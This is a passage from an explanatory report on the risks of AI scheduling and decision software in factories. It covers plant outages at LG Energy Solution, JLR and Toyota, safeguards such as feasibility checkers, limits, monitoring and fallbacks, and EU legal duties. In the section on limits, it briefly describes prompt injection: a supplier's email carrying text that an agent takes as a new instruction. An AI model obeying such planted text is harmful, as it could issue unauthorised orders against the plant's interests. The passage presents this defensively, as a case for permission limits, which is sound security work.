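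A factory could use the method wherever the same departure from the schedule recurs. If setters always leave the job with the heavy fixture until a second person arrives at 07:00, a schedule that starts it at 06:00 will be wrong every day. Scheduling the job for 07:00 doesn't delay it, since it starts then anyway, and the solver can fill the first hour with other work.

The plant should ask people the reasons for their habits before it adapts the software to match. In the pump-housing plant, the software might learn that operators never start housings on both mills at once, and stop proposing it. The schedules would improve, but nobody would find out that the model left out a fixture the two mills share. The software could then assign that fixture to two jobs at once when another product needed it.

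## When the system itself stops

A planner who distrusts a schedule can override it, but not when the system is down. The harm from an outage depends on how long the plant can run without its software. A heavily automated plant may manage only an hour or two, even if every machine works.

### Why going back to paper is hard

A plant like the one that makes the pump housings could once run on paper. A card travelled with each pallet, a board on the wall showed the week's jobs, and a clerk telephoned the foundry for castings. Software took over these tasks one at a time, and once it worked, the plant had no reason to keep printing cards.

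If the plant's network fails at 10:00, just as the newer mill starts its run of 357 housings, the mill's controller keeps working because it already holds the cutting program. The other functions fail at different speeds.

| What the plant loses | What the software did | When the loss hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Sent vehicles to bring and collect pallets | After 47 minutes, or 94 if a spare pallet stands beside the mill |
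| Job sequence | Showed the operator which job comes next | When the run ends, about seven hours later |
| Labels | Printed an order and serial number for each pallet | The same day, as unmarked pallets pile up at washing |
| Quality records | Stored each measurement under its serial number | At dispatch, if the customer refuses parts without records |
| Calls for parts | Sent orders to the foundry | After three or four days, when the 300 castings in the store run out |

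Job sequencing is the easiest function to replace for a day or two, because a foreman can write the sequence on a whiteboard. Transport is much harder. If the plant moves 20 pallets an hour and a dispatcher with a radio needs four minutes for each, dispatching an hour's pallets takes 80 minutes. Pallets may also be hard to find, because many warehouse programs put each one in whatever space is free and only the database shows where it is.

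A plant with ten products might keep running at half speed using paper schedules, but the Siemens factory in Erlangen, with more than 1,000 products, probably could not. Planners who have mostly approved schedules for years may also be slow to build one by hand.

Manual methods suit office tasks better than production, because office transactions are fewer and can wait. While the systems of the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) were down in September 2025, its UK factories built no cars, but the company settled suppliers' invoices through a manual payment system (JLR, 2025). It also registered new cars by telephoning the UK's vehicle licensing agency, according to Autocar.

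### How an office fault reaches a working machine

Many plants used to keep operational technology, the computers and networks that control physical equipment, separate from the office network, but a decision support system exchanges data with both. Lim Jong-in of Soongsil University in Seoul argues that this exchange makes operational technology vulnerable to attacks on the office systems (quoted in Lee, 2026, *LG Energy Solution shutdown exposes cyber risks of connected factories*).

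A fault can stop production without damaging any machine. In September 2025 a cyberattack knocked out the order and shipping systems of the Japanese brewer Asahi. The attackers did not reach its production systems, but the company could not run its plants without the other two. It restored ordering and shipping in early December, and logistics returned to normal only in February 2026. 박 (2026), who describes the case for ZDNet Korea in *IT-OT 조직, 서로가 서로를 모른다*, adds that many plants stop because their owners disconnect them to keep an attack from spreading.

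Disconnecting is a reasonable precaution, but the company accepts a definite loss to avoid a possible one. It then also has to show that each plant is safe before restarting it. A plant that could keep running while cut off from the office network would lose much less by disconnecting, but such plants seem to be uncommon. The security company Dragos found poor separation between office and plant networks in 81% of the security assessments in its February 2026 report, according to 박.

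### LG Energy Solution, December 2026

LG Energy Solution, a South Korean maker of electric car batteries, has 15 plants in six countries. Early on Sunday, 6 December 2026, it detected an attack on its network. About two and a half hours later, at around 07:00, it cut off its networks in South Korea and abroad, and production stopped at all 15 plants.

LG Energy Solution reportedly suspected ransomware, which encrypts data so that attackers can demand payment for unlocking it. Antoniuk (2026), in *Battery giant LG Energy Solution restarts some factories after cyberattack halts production*, reports that the company's internal investigation found no sign that the attackers had stolen technology or taken control of a plant. The company said later checks showed that the malicious software had never become active. By that account, the company's precautions caused the whole stoppage.

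The restart took far longer than the shutdown. 황 (2026) reports in *LG엔솔, 이틀 만에 생산시설 15곳 중 13곳 재가동⋯中·인니 2곳 남아* that seven US plants resumed after about 32 hours, three plants in China and Poland after 39, and that 13 of the 15 plants were running after about 49 hours. 이 (2026) reports in *'공장 셧다운' 부른 해킹…제조 강국 韓, 사이버 대응엔 '구멍'* that the last two, in China and Indonesia, were still idle on the morning of 9 December.

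Before each restart, the company removed the malicious software and checked the plant's security. Battery quality depends on temperature, humidity and machine settings, so a wrong value can spoil a batch or make it unsafe. *사이버 공격에 멈춘 LG엔솔 글로벌 공장…해외선 수주간 생산 차질* (권 and 황, 2026) reports that Park Chul-wan of Seojeong University saw no reason to think the production lines were faulty, but warned that running them without checking whether the attack had changed the process settings could do more damage than the stoppage.

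박 links the size of the stoppage to how much the company has concentrated in Ochang, south of Seoul. The company tests new production methods there before introducing them abroad, and it runs a monitoring centre there that uses AI to analyse video from production lines around the world. It is unclear from the available accounts whether the other plants could have run without that centre. The company may have stopped them only because it had not yet checked them. Either way, the cause was the severed connection, and no account describes a wrong AI decision.

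According to Lee, the brokerage Hanwha Investment & Securities estimated that up to 314.5 billion won ($238 million) of revenue was at risk over three days. This is a ceiling because it assumes that all 15 plants stayed closed for all three days. It matches three days of average sales, based on the quarterly sales of 9.64 trillion won reported in The Korea Times' *LG Energy resumes operations at 13 plants after cyberattack* (2026). If every plant brings in equal revenue and the last two reopened after exactly three days, the company lost about 630 of 1,080 plant-hours, which would reduce the estimate to about 184 billion won.

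The company's stock exchange filing included a much larger number, 7.66 trillion won. That is the Korean parent company's total 2025 sales, and 파이낸셜뉴스's *LG엔솔, 사이버공격에 초유의 공장 셧다운 후 재가동 수순(종합2보)* (2026) explains that it is not the loss.

The final loss could be smaller than any of these estimates, because the company can sell from stock and raise output later. Plants that normally run close to full capacity will take longest to catch up.

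### Jaguar Land Rover, 2025

JLR also shut down its own systems. It said in its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), issued on 2 September, that it did so to limit the effect of an attack, and that the shutdown had severely disrupted sales and production. Its UK factories stopped for five weeks from 1 September, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*.

A carmaker needs much of its software working before it can build a car, as the order of JLR's recovery shows. By 25 September JLR had restored invoicing capacity, much of its global parts warehouse, and the system that records sales to dealers. Engine and battery assembly and the presses that stamp body panels restarted on 8 October, followed by the vehicle lines in Slovakia and at Solihull in England. Output returned to normal in mid-November, about ten and a half weeks after the stoppage began.

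JLR's direct costs from the attack were £196 million between July and September, according to WardsAuto, and another £64 million between October and December, according to JLR (2026). These figures exclude lost sales. Profit before tax and exceptional items was about £1.7 billion lower over the two quarters than a year earlier, but American tariffs, weaker sales in China and the planned end of older Jaguar models also reduced profit, so the attack's share is unknown. Revenue recovered more slowly than production because finished cars still had to reach dealers around the world.

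The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyber incidents, estimated that the Jaguar Land Rover attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* reports that the attack also affected more than 5,000 other organisations. The estimate allowed for a recovery as late as January 2026. Production returned to normal about six weeks earlier, so the true cost may be lower, although the centre also warned that its figure could rise.

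### Toyota, 2023

In late August 2023 a failure in the parts-ordering system, not a cyberattack, stopped all 14 of Toyota's car assembly plants in Japan for about a day. The company explained the following week that the servers had run out of disk space while staff were deleting and reorganising data during routine maintenance. The backup ran on the same system, so it failed in the same way.

Without the ordering system, Toyota could not order parts from its suppliers. It keeps little stock, so its assembly lines had nothing to build with, even though they still worked. Engineers moved the data to a server with more space, and the plants restarted the next day.

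People sometimes confuse the 2023 stoppage with one in March 2022, when a cyberattack on the parts supplier Kojima Press Industry closed the same number of Toyota plants for a day and delayed about 13,000 cars. The 2023 stoppage lasted about as long, so it probably delayed a similar number.

| | LG Energy Solution, 2026 | Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Toyota, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Suspected ransomware, after which the company cut its networks | Cyberattack, after which the company shut down its systems | Full disk during database maintenance |
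| Duration | 32 hours to the first restarts, 49 hours to 13 of 15 plants | Five weeks to the first restarts, about ten and a half to normal output | About a day |
| Cost | Less than 314.5 billion won of revenue, partly recoverable | £260 million in direct costs, about £1.9 billion for the UK economy | Perhaps 13,000 cars delayed |
| What let production resume | Removal of malicious software and a check of each plant | Restoration of office and logistics systems in stages | Transfer of the data to a larger server |

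The three stoppages are evidence of the risk of depending on connected software. None began with a bad schedule or a wrong prediction, and a plant whose scheduling program used no AI could have stopped for the same reasons.

The number of plants does not explain why some stoppages lasted longer than others. Toyota knew what had failed and had no intruder to look for, so it needed only a working server. LG had to check every plant, but apparently caught the attack before it did damage. Other manufacturers took longer. The German battery maker Varta needed about a month to restart most of its five plants in 2024, and the American dairy company Fairlife needed about 11 days in July 2026. 황 reports that in a 2025 survey by the security company Sophos, 58% of manufacturers hit by ransomware had fully recovered within a week.

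A backup that shares a weakness with the main system can fail along with it. This happened to Toyota and, according to a backup-software company that described the case at a 2026 conference, to a Chinese car-parts maker. The parts maker copied its MES and ERP data every night, but the backup server was on the same network as the production servers, and attackers destroyed the copies first. The factory then could not schedule production or ship or trace parts. The software company sells a remedy, but the failure it describes is plausible.

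### Many plants, one service

In November 2025 ransomware disrupted one of LG Energy Solution's overseas plants. A year later, 15 plants stopped at the same time. Lee Yong-joon of Far East University in South Korea told 박 that plants which share a cloud service can all stop if somebody attacks one of them.

Sharing one cloud scheduling service can reduce a company's total downtime but make its worst day much worse. Suppose a company has 15 plants, each with its own scheduling server that fails for one day a year. The company loses 15 plant-days a year, almost always one plant at a time, so the other 14 can often take over urgent orders. If all 15 plants use one cloud service that fails for one day a year, the company still loses 15 plant-days, but all on the same day, when no other plant can help. A well-run cloud service may fail less often than small servers looked after by busy local staff,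 so the company may lose fewer plant-days in total.

A breach at a shared IT supplier can also affect several companies at once. On the weekend of the attack, LG CNS, which provides IT services to the LG group, found signs of a breach in the remote desktops it runs for several group companies. Nobody has established a link to the attack on the battery plants. LG Electronics suspended its cloud desktops as a precaution and moved staff to ordinary computers so work could continue. But a planner can't switch to a local copy of a scheduling program that exists only in the cloud.

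The JLR stoppage hurt thousands of businesses because one customer stopped buying, and many of them had no fault in their own computers. Will Mayes, who heads the Cyber Monitoring Centre, contrasted it with failures that spread through shared software. A small supplier can therefore be at as much risk from a customer's software as from its own. JLR responded by paying qualifying suppliers shortly after they received an order, up to 120 days sooner than usual.

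A shared model can cause trouble even when it runs without interruption. Suppose ten plants buy castings from the same foundry, and each plant's weekly orders have a standard deviation of 87. If the orders vary independently, highs and lows partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is about 275. If all ten plants use the same forecasting model and it makes the same error for each, the variations add up, and the standard deviation of the total can reach 870, even though each planner sees only a small error.

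### When a model changes overnight

A plant that rents a model from a vendor also depends on the vendor's decisions about updates. The large improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 in writing feasible schedules took only seven weeks. A decline could come just as suddenly and might not produce an error message.

An update can also improve a model on average but make it worse for one plant. Suppose the new model sometimes misreads "cutter down until two" as "cutter down for two hours", which the old one never did. The plant would first notice the problem when the cutter stayed broken two hours longer than planned. If 30 plants use the same service, all 30 may get the new behaviour on the same morning, and each may look for the fault in its own data.

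A bad software update can spread quickly. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, although CrowdStrike withdrew it in less than two hours. Those crashes were obvious, but a change in an AI model's behavior may not be. A plant can delay such changes by staying on one version of the model, but only until the vendor withdraws that version.

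### How often attackers hit manufacturers

The security company Intel 471 counted 1,379 cases of ransomware and data extortion against manufacturers worldwide between January and October 2026, 16.8% of all the cases it tracked. Dragos counted 747 ransomware incidents at manufacturers in the second quarter of 2026, 65% of the 1,140 it recorded at industrial organisations.

The two shares differ because Intel 471 calculates manufacturers' share of all victims, while Dragos calculates their share of industrial victims only. The counts are harder to reconcile, because Intel 471's figure averages about 414 cases a quarter, little more than half of the Dragos figure, although it also covers extortion without encryption. The two companies probably define manufacturers or confirm cases differently. Both sell security services, and neither number shows how many plants stopped, since attackers can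 steal a company's files without interrupting its production.

Many attacks also stay secret. *Cyberattacks hit global companies from factory floors to IPO* (2026), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, quotes Nobuo Miwa of the Tokyo security firm S&J Corp., who said the public learns of "only a tiny fraction" of them. LG's shutdown became public because it was too large to hide and the company had to file a notice with the stock exchange. A privately owned plant that loses two days of production may tell only its customers.

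The US Government Accountability Office says generative AI has made cyberattacks faster and more precise, but 황 and 박 (2026) note in *해킹에 멈춰선 LG엔솔 글로벌 공장…AI 시대 제조업 '보안 경고등'* that nobody has confirmed whether LG's attackers used it.

### Stoppages that start with bad advice

The well-known stoppages all have a visible cause, such as an attack or a full disk. A stoppage that began with an AI recommendation or an agent's action would be much harder to recognise. If a schedule sends a job to a mill while the fixture it needs is still in another machine, the operator waits 40 minutes and enters a code such as "waiting for tool". Most lists of stoppage codes have no entry for a wrong instruction. If the planner approved the schedule, the company may record a human error. If nobody kept the data the system used, the cause may be impossible to find later.

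Such losses also tend to be small and spread out, so companies don't report them in filings and the press doesn't cover them. If a system's bad advice makes the bottleneck lose 20 minutes in each of three daily shifts, the losses add up to 250 hours over 250 working days. That is about five times the 49 hours LG took to restart most of its plants, but it would appear in the records as hundreds of unrelated short waits.

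The lack of famous cases is therefore weak evidence that bad advice seldom stops plants, and it is no evidence that such stoppages are common. The same short waits also have many ordinary causes. To begin telling these causes apart, a plant could add "wrong or impossible instruction" to the operators' list of stoppage codes and save the data and model version used to produce each schedule.

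## Checks, fallbacks and legal duties

A plant can check a proposal at several points between the data and the shop floor. It needs more than one check because each detects only some kinds of error.

### Checking the data

Before scheduling starts, ordinary code can check whether each input is recent, physically possible and consistent with other records. It might reject a machine status more than 15 minutes old, or a six-second cycle time for a housing. It can also subtract reservations from stock, which would show that the plant is 55 castings short for the customer's 200 extra housings.

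These tests miss values that are plausible but wrong. If 60 of the free castings have unrecorded cracks, the records still agree with each other and nothing looks unusual.

Strict tests also cause interruptions. If the software runs 40 tests before each schedule and each test gives a false alarm 1% of the time, about a third of runs will have at least one false alarm. A failed test should therefore hold back only the jobs that depend on the doubtful value.

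### Testing the schedule independently

A separate program can test whether the finished schedule is feasible. It sorts each machine's operations by start time and checks that none starts before the previous one finishes, then does the same for each job. Checking the three-job workshop takes only seven comparisons.

The checker needs its own list of rules, and should read operations and durations from the plant's records instead of the solver's input. It would then catch a schedule that drills B before cutting it, or one that allows five hours for a six-hour drilling job. If the checker and the solver use the same list, and nobody has entered the fixture that two mills share, both programs will accept a schedule that uses it on both mills at once.

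*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (Van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang, 2025) lists constraints that a scheduling model may leave out, including set-up times that depend on the sequence, planned maintenance, material and staff. A plant could start with that list, and the reasons operators have given for refusing instructions, when building its checker.

The checker would still pass the 17-hour schedule that results from misreading "B is urgent". It can catch some of these cases by comparing each new schedule with a plain right shift of the old one and rejecting the new schedule if it finishes later.

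### Limiting changes and permissions

A limit on the size of a change catches large errors whatever their cause. In the earlier ordering example, the software would have ordered 640 castings instead of 380 because it had missed 260 ordered by telephone. The plant's weekly orders average 400 with a standard deviation of 87, so a limit two standard deviations above the average would hold back any order over 574, including this one. If orders follow a normal distribution, it would also hold back about one correct order a year. But if the software had missed only 100 castings, it would have ordered 480, which is within the limit.

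Each limit on a single action also needs a cap on the total over time, because an agent that may move five jobs at a time can move 150 in an hour if it acts every two minutes. After a serious breakdown, half the schedule may need to change, so the system should send proposals over the limit to the planner rather than discard them.

Agents need limits that hold even when the agents make mistakes. An instruction such as "never release an order" is weak protection because the model may misread it. A supplier's e-mail could also contain text that the model treats as a new instruction, an attack called prompt injection. The plant should instead set the limit in the ERP software by giving the agent an account that can read stock and draft orders but cannot release them. A successful attack would then produce only a bad draft.

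*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with other US agencies and partners in six countries, recommends a similar separation for data. The plant sends copies of its production data out of the control network, and the AI works on the copies without standing access to it. The proposed schedule still has to get back into the network, so the plant needs one route through the MES that accepts only schedules the checker has passed. The copies may also be a few minutes old, which makes the test of their age more important.

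### Approval

Planners should see a proposal after the automatic checks, so that they can focus on what the software cannot judge. They may know that a customer has just cancelled, or that an order marked "urgent" is due on Friday, not today. Planners miss errors in facts that the screen does not show, and their approval adds little if they accept proposals without reading them.

An approval can also rest on an outdated plan. Suppose the software computes a plan at 10:00, the mill fails at 10:30 and the planner approves the plan at 10:40 without knowing about the failure. The software should repeat the data and feasibility checks when it releases the plan, and ask for approval again if anything important has changed.

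### Safety functions outside the optimiser's reach

Machines have safety functions that protect people, such as an interlock that stops the spindle when somebody opens the door or a scanner that stops a vehicle when somebody steps in front of it. These functions should run on separate controllers that accept no settings from the scheduling system, so that a vehicle still stops for people even if a bad schedule sends it down a crowded aisle. CISA advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

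Safety functions work whatever the cause of the danger, including errors that the scheduler's designers never considered. They do not prevent commercial harm. For example, an interlock will not stop the mill from cutting 200 housings that nobody ordered.

### Monitoring

Some errors become visible only after release. Van Remmerden and colleagues recommend watching for changes in the mix of jobs, processing times and machine availability, because any such change may mean that a learned policy needs retraining. A plant can also count the instructions that operators report as impossible.

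Suppose operators normally report an average of two such instructions per shift, and the plant raises an alarm at six. If the reports are independent, chance alone would set off the alarm in about 1.7% of shifts, or once every 20 days with three shifts a day. If the average rose to four, the alarm would sound in about 21% of shifts, so the plant would usually notice within two days.

Monitoring limits how long an error lasts but does not prevent the first losses. It also misses errors that look normal, such as schedules that are feasible but a little longer than necessary. Operators see nothing to report in these schedules, and only an occasional comparison with a solver or another method will reveal the waste.

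### Fallbacks and recovery drills

A fallback is a simpler method that takes over when the system fails or somebody doubts it. A plant can have several, starting with keeping the last valid schedule and delaying operations as needed. When that schedule no longer fits, each machine can follow a dispatching rule such as earliest due date. If the network is also down, the shift leader can apply the same rule to a printed list.

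Some evidence supports using simple rules as a fallback. *PORL* (2026) tested learned policies on a simulated shop floor that differed from the one used in training, and found dispatching rules more robust to the change. The test covered only one kind of change, on artificial problems with ten jobs and ten machines. A rule that suits one plant can fail badly in another, as the chip-plant simulations showed, so a plant should test its fallback rule on its own past orders.

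Staff cannot apply a dispatching rule if the list of waiting jobs exists only on the server that is down, so the software could save the list to a local computer or print it every hour. CISA advises operators to make sure they can return to traditional automation or manual work, and to ask vendors whether a product can run on site without constant internet access and whether the operator can switch off its AI features.

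Staff need to practise switching to work without the scheduling system. Once a quarter, during a quiet shift, the plant could disconnect the system for two hours and record how long staff take to issue the first correct job and find ten named pallets. Separately, IT staff could test the backup by restoring the software from it onto a clean computer.

Each drill should include the return to normal operation. If the mill makes 203 housings during a four-hour outage and nobody enters them afterwards, the restarted system will schedule the same four hours of work again.

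### Settings for three decisions

The plant can combine these safeguards differently for each decision. The limits below are illustrative, and the levels refer to the scale of authority, from 1 (informs) to 4 (acts alone).

| | Reorder a machine's queue | Move work to another line | Release a purchase order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Level 4, for jobs outside the frozen period | Level 2 | Level 2 |
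| Check | Feasibility test, and a cap on jobs moved per shift | Feasibility test on both lines, including tools and staff, then the planner's approval | Stock, reservations and open orders, then the buyer's approval, plus a second person's above 574 castings |
| Time limit | 30 seconds | 15 minutes | The supplier's daily deadline |
| Fallback | Earliest due date, from a local list | The old plan stands and the shift leader gets a call | The order waits and a deputy gets an alert |

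Changes to queues and vehicle routes are frequent and easy to reverse, so the system can make them without approval. Moving work to another line can require a 40-minute changeover and affects two teams, so the old plan should stay in place unless someone approves the move.

A lack of response is more harmful in purchasing. The plant uses about 80 castings per working day and keeps a safety stock of 140, so each day's delay in ordering uses up more than half of that reserve. The deputy's alert therefore matters as much as the spending limit.

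### Introducing the system in stages

Van Remmerden and colleagues trained a dispatching policy entirely on randomly generated schedules, without letting it experiment in a simulator. They did not test it in a working plant. For such a test, they recommend evaluating the policy on plant data not used in training, comparing it with existing methods, keeping a feasible fallback and monitoring for change. They also suggest measuring how well the training data cover the policy's decisions. These precautions suit solvers and agents too, and a plant can apply them in four stages.

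In a replay test, the system schedules past weeks that it has not trained on. It must use the data as they stood at the time, including late and wrong entries, because corrected records would make the system look better than it is. The plant compares the results with its current rules, a solver and the planner's actual schedule.

On 80 standard job-shop problems, van Remmerden and colleagues' policy produced schedules that were on average 15.2% longer than the best known, compared with 19.4% for the better of two simple rules and 2.0% for a solver with a 30-minute limit. A plant that compared the policy only with rules would miss the solver, which is the best of these options for any decision that can wait half an hour.

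The system then runs beside the planner on live data, but its proposals have no effect. This reveals problems that may not show up when past data is replayed, such as messages that arrive late. The trial must be long enough to reveal rare errors. If a system makes n independent proposals and none is impossible, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of impossible proposals is about 3/n. After 300 proposals, that limit is 1%, or more than one impossible proposal a shift at 120 proposals per shift. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 proposals with no impossible ones, or 25 shifts.

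Only a live trial shows how people respond to the advice and how the system handles the results of its own decisions. The plant should run the trial on one production line with spare capacity, so that mistakes don't hold up the whole plant, and start at Level 2. It should also decide in advance what result would justify going further. In an invented example from CISA, a company buying software to predict generator failures does this by setting targets such as 25% less downtime.

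Alternating weeks with and without the system gives a fairer comparison than before and after, but a trial on one line can measure only large gains. If OEE normally varies by 4 percentage points from week to week (one standard deviation), the plant needs about ten weeks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 2-point gain takes about 63 weeks of each kind, so when the expected gain is small, the trial is mainly useful for finding failures.

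Extending the system from one line to the whole plant creates conflicts that don't arise on a single line, such as two lines needing the same vehicle or setter. The plant should widen the system's coverage and raise its authority at different times, so that staff can tell which change caused a problem. Each new version of the model should go through replay again and run alongside the planner for a short period.

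### When the EU treats a system as high-risk

The main duties in the EU's AI Act concern AI systems that it classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act from 27 July 2026, changing a key definition and the dates. A factory system can become high-risk in two main ways.

One way for an AI system to count as high-risk under the EU AI Act is to be a safety component of a product, such as a machine, that falls under certain EU product laws and needs an outside safety assessment. A safety component is a part that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure endangers them. An amendment to the Act excludes software used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency, automation or quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

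Software that only sets the order of jobs on a mill should therefore fall outside the category, while software that stops a vehicle when a person is in the way falls inside it. Fleet software is harder to classify. If each vehicle has its own scanner and brakes, a routing mistake causes a delay. If the routing software alone keeps vehicles away from people, a failure endangers those people, and the software probably counts as a safety component. Giving vehicles separate safety functions may therefore affect the software's legal status as well as the physical risk.

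The other way is through the Act's list, which includes AI systems that allocate tasks to workers based on individual behaviour or personal traits, and those that monitor or evaluate workers' performance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for consultation in May 2026, gives examples that a factory can use, though the final text may differ.

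| What the system does | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Allocates work by availability, location or possession of a forklift permit | Not high-risk |
| Allocates shifts by punctuality, refused shifts or performance ratings | High-risk |
| Rates workers on deliveries per hour | High-risk |
| Warns only the worker concerned about a possible mistake, without pressure to work faster | Not high-risk |

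A scheduler could cross this line almost by accident. If a model learns how long each setter takes and the solver gives difficult jobs to the fastest one, the schedule depends on individual productivity, which the Commission counts as a personal trait. A plant can avoid this by using average times for each operation and recording only whether a setter has the required qualification.

A planner's approval does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people. The Commission would also treat agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose as one system, so splitting the task among them would not avoid the rules.

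### Oversight duties and dates

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it and stop it safely. Companies that use such a system must assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act, and must tell affected workers before using it in the workplace. A company would struggle to show that its oversight is effective if a planner receives 120 proposals a shift and has no time to check them.

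The high-risk rules do not apply yet. These are the dates as of December 2026:

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | January 2027 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, including managing workers | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for safety components of products | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |
| AI requirements added to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

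If ordinary scheduling software counts as AI, the AI Act already requires its providers and users to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Under the amendment, they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. A solver may count as AI, because the amendment's list of AI technologies includes systems "based on search and optimisation".

### Machinery and operational technology

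*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. It applies mainly to companies that make or sell machines, not those that schedule work on them. Safety components whose behaviour changes through machine learning need an outside assessment. The manufacturer must also set limits on the safety functions, and neither operators nor the machine's own learning may change settings in a way that could create a hazard.

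A plant can take on the manufacturer's duties if it changes a machine, physically or digitally, in a way that creates a hazard needing new protective measures. Sending a list of jobs to a mill should not trigger those duties, but letting an optimiser raise a robot's speed beyond its intended limits might.

The 2026 amendment makes the Machinery Regulation the main law for AI in machinery. The Commission must add requirements to it that match those of the AI Act. According to EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, machine manufacturers should then, in principle, not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

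CISA's guidance is voluntary and addresses operators of critical infrastructure, such as water and power. A maker of pump housings is unlikely to be such an operator, but most of the advice suits it. CISA recommends first asking whether an established tool would do the job, and limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person involved. Like Bainbridge, CISA is also concerned about the loss of manual skills.

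### What falls outside, and two objections

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not cover a system that schedules jobs, moves pallets or proposes purchases, as long as it is not used to protect people or evaluate workers. The Machinery Regulation does not normally cover it either. Neither law requires such a system to have a feasibility check or a fallback. If a bad schedule delays a delivery, the plant and the customer have to rely on their contracts. Workplace safety and data protection laws still apply.

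The EU agreed that the rules were too heavy and changed them. It found that delays to technical standards and national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that the old definition of a safety component risked covering too many systems. The guidance was also late. Companies had expected the draft by February 2026, according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the draft separates safety functions from optimisation and quality control, which should reassure most vendors of scheduling software.

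The argument that the rules are too light is strongest for workers. Privately used systems that reached the market before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, as are later copies of the same type and model. In 2029, a factory could therefore buy such a system to rank its workers and legally use it without the Act's oversight duties. Software changes often, so many products will lose this exemption, but vendors have an incentive to describe each change as minor.

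Extending the high-risk rules to every scheduler would be harder to justify, because most of the harm from a bad schedule is commercial and the plant that chose the system bears much of it. Suppliers can also lose orders when a customer's plant stops. They can ask for a tested fallback in their contracts, but a small foundry may not have the bargaining power to get one.
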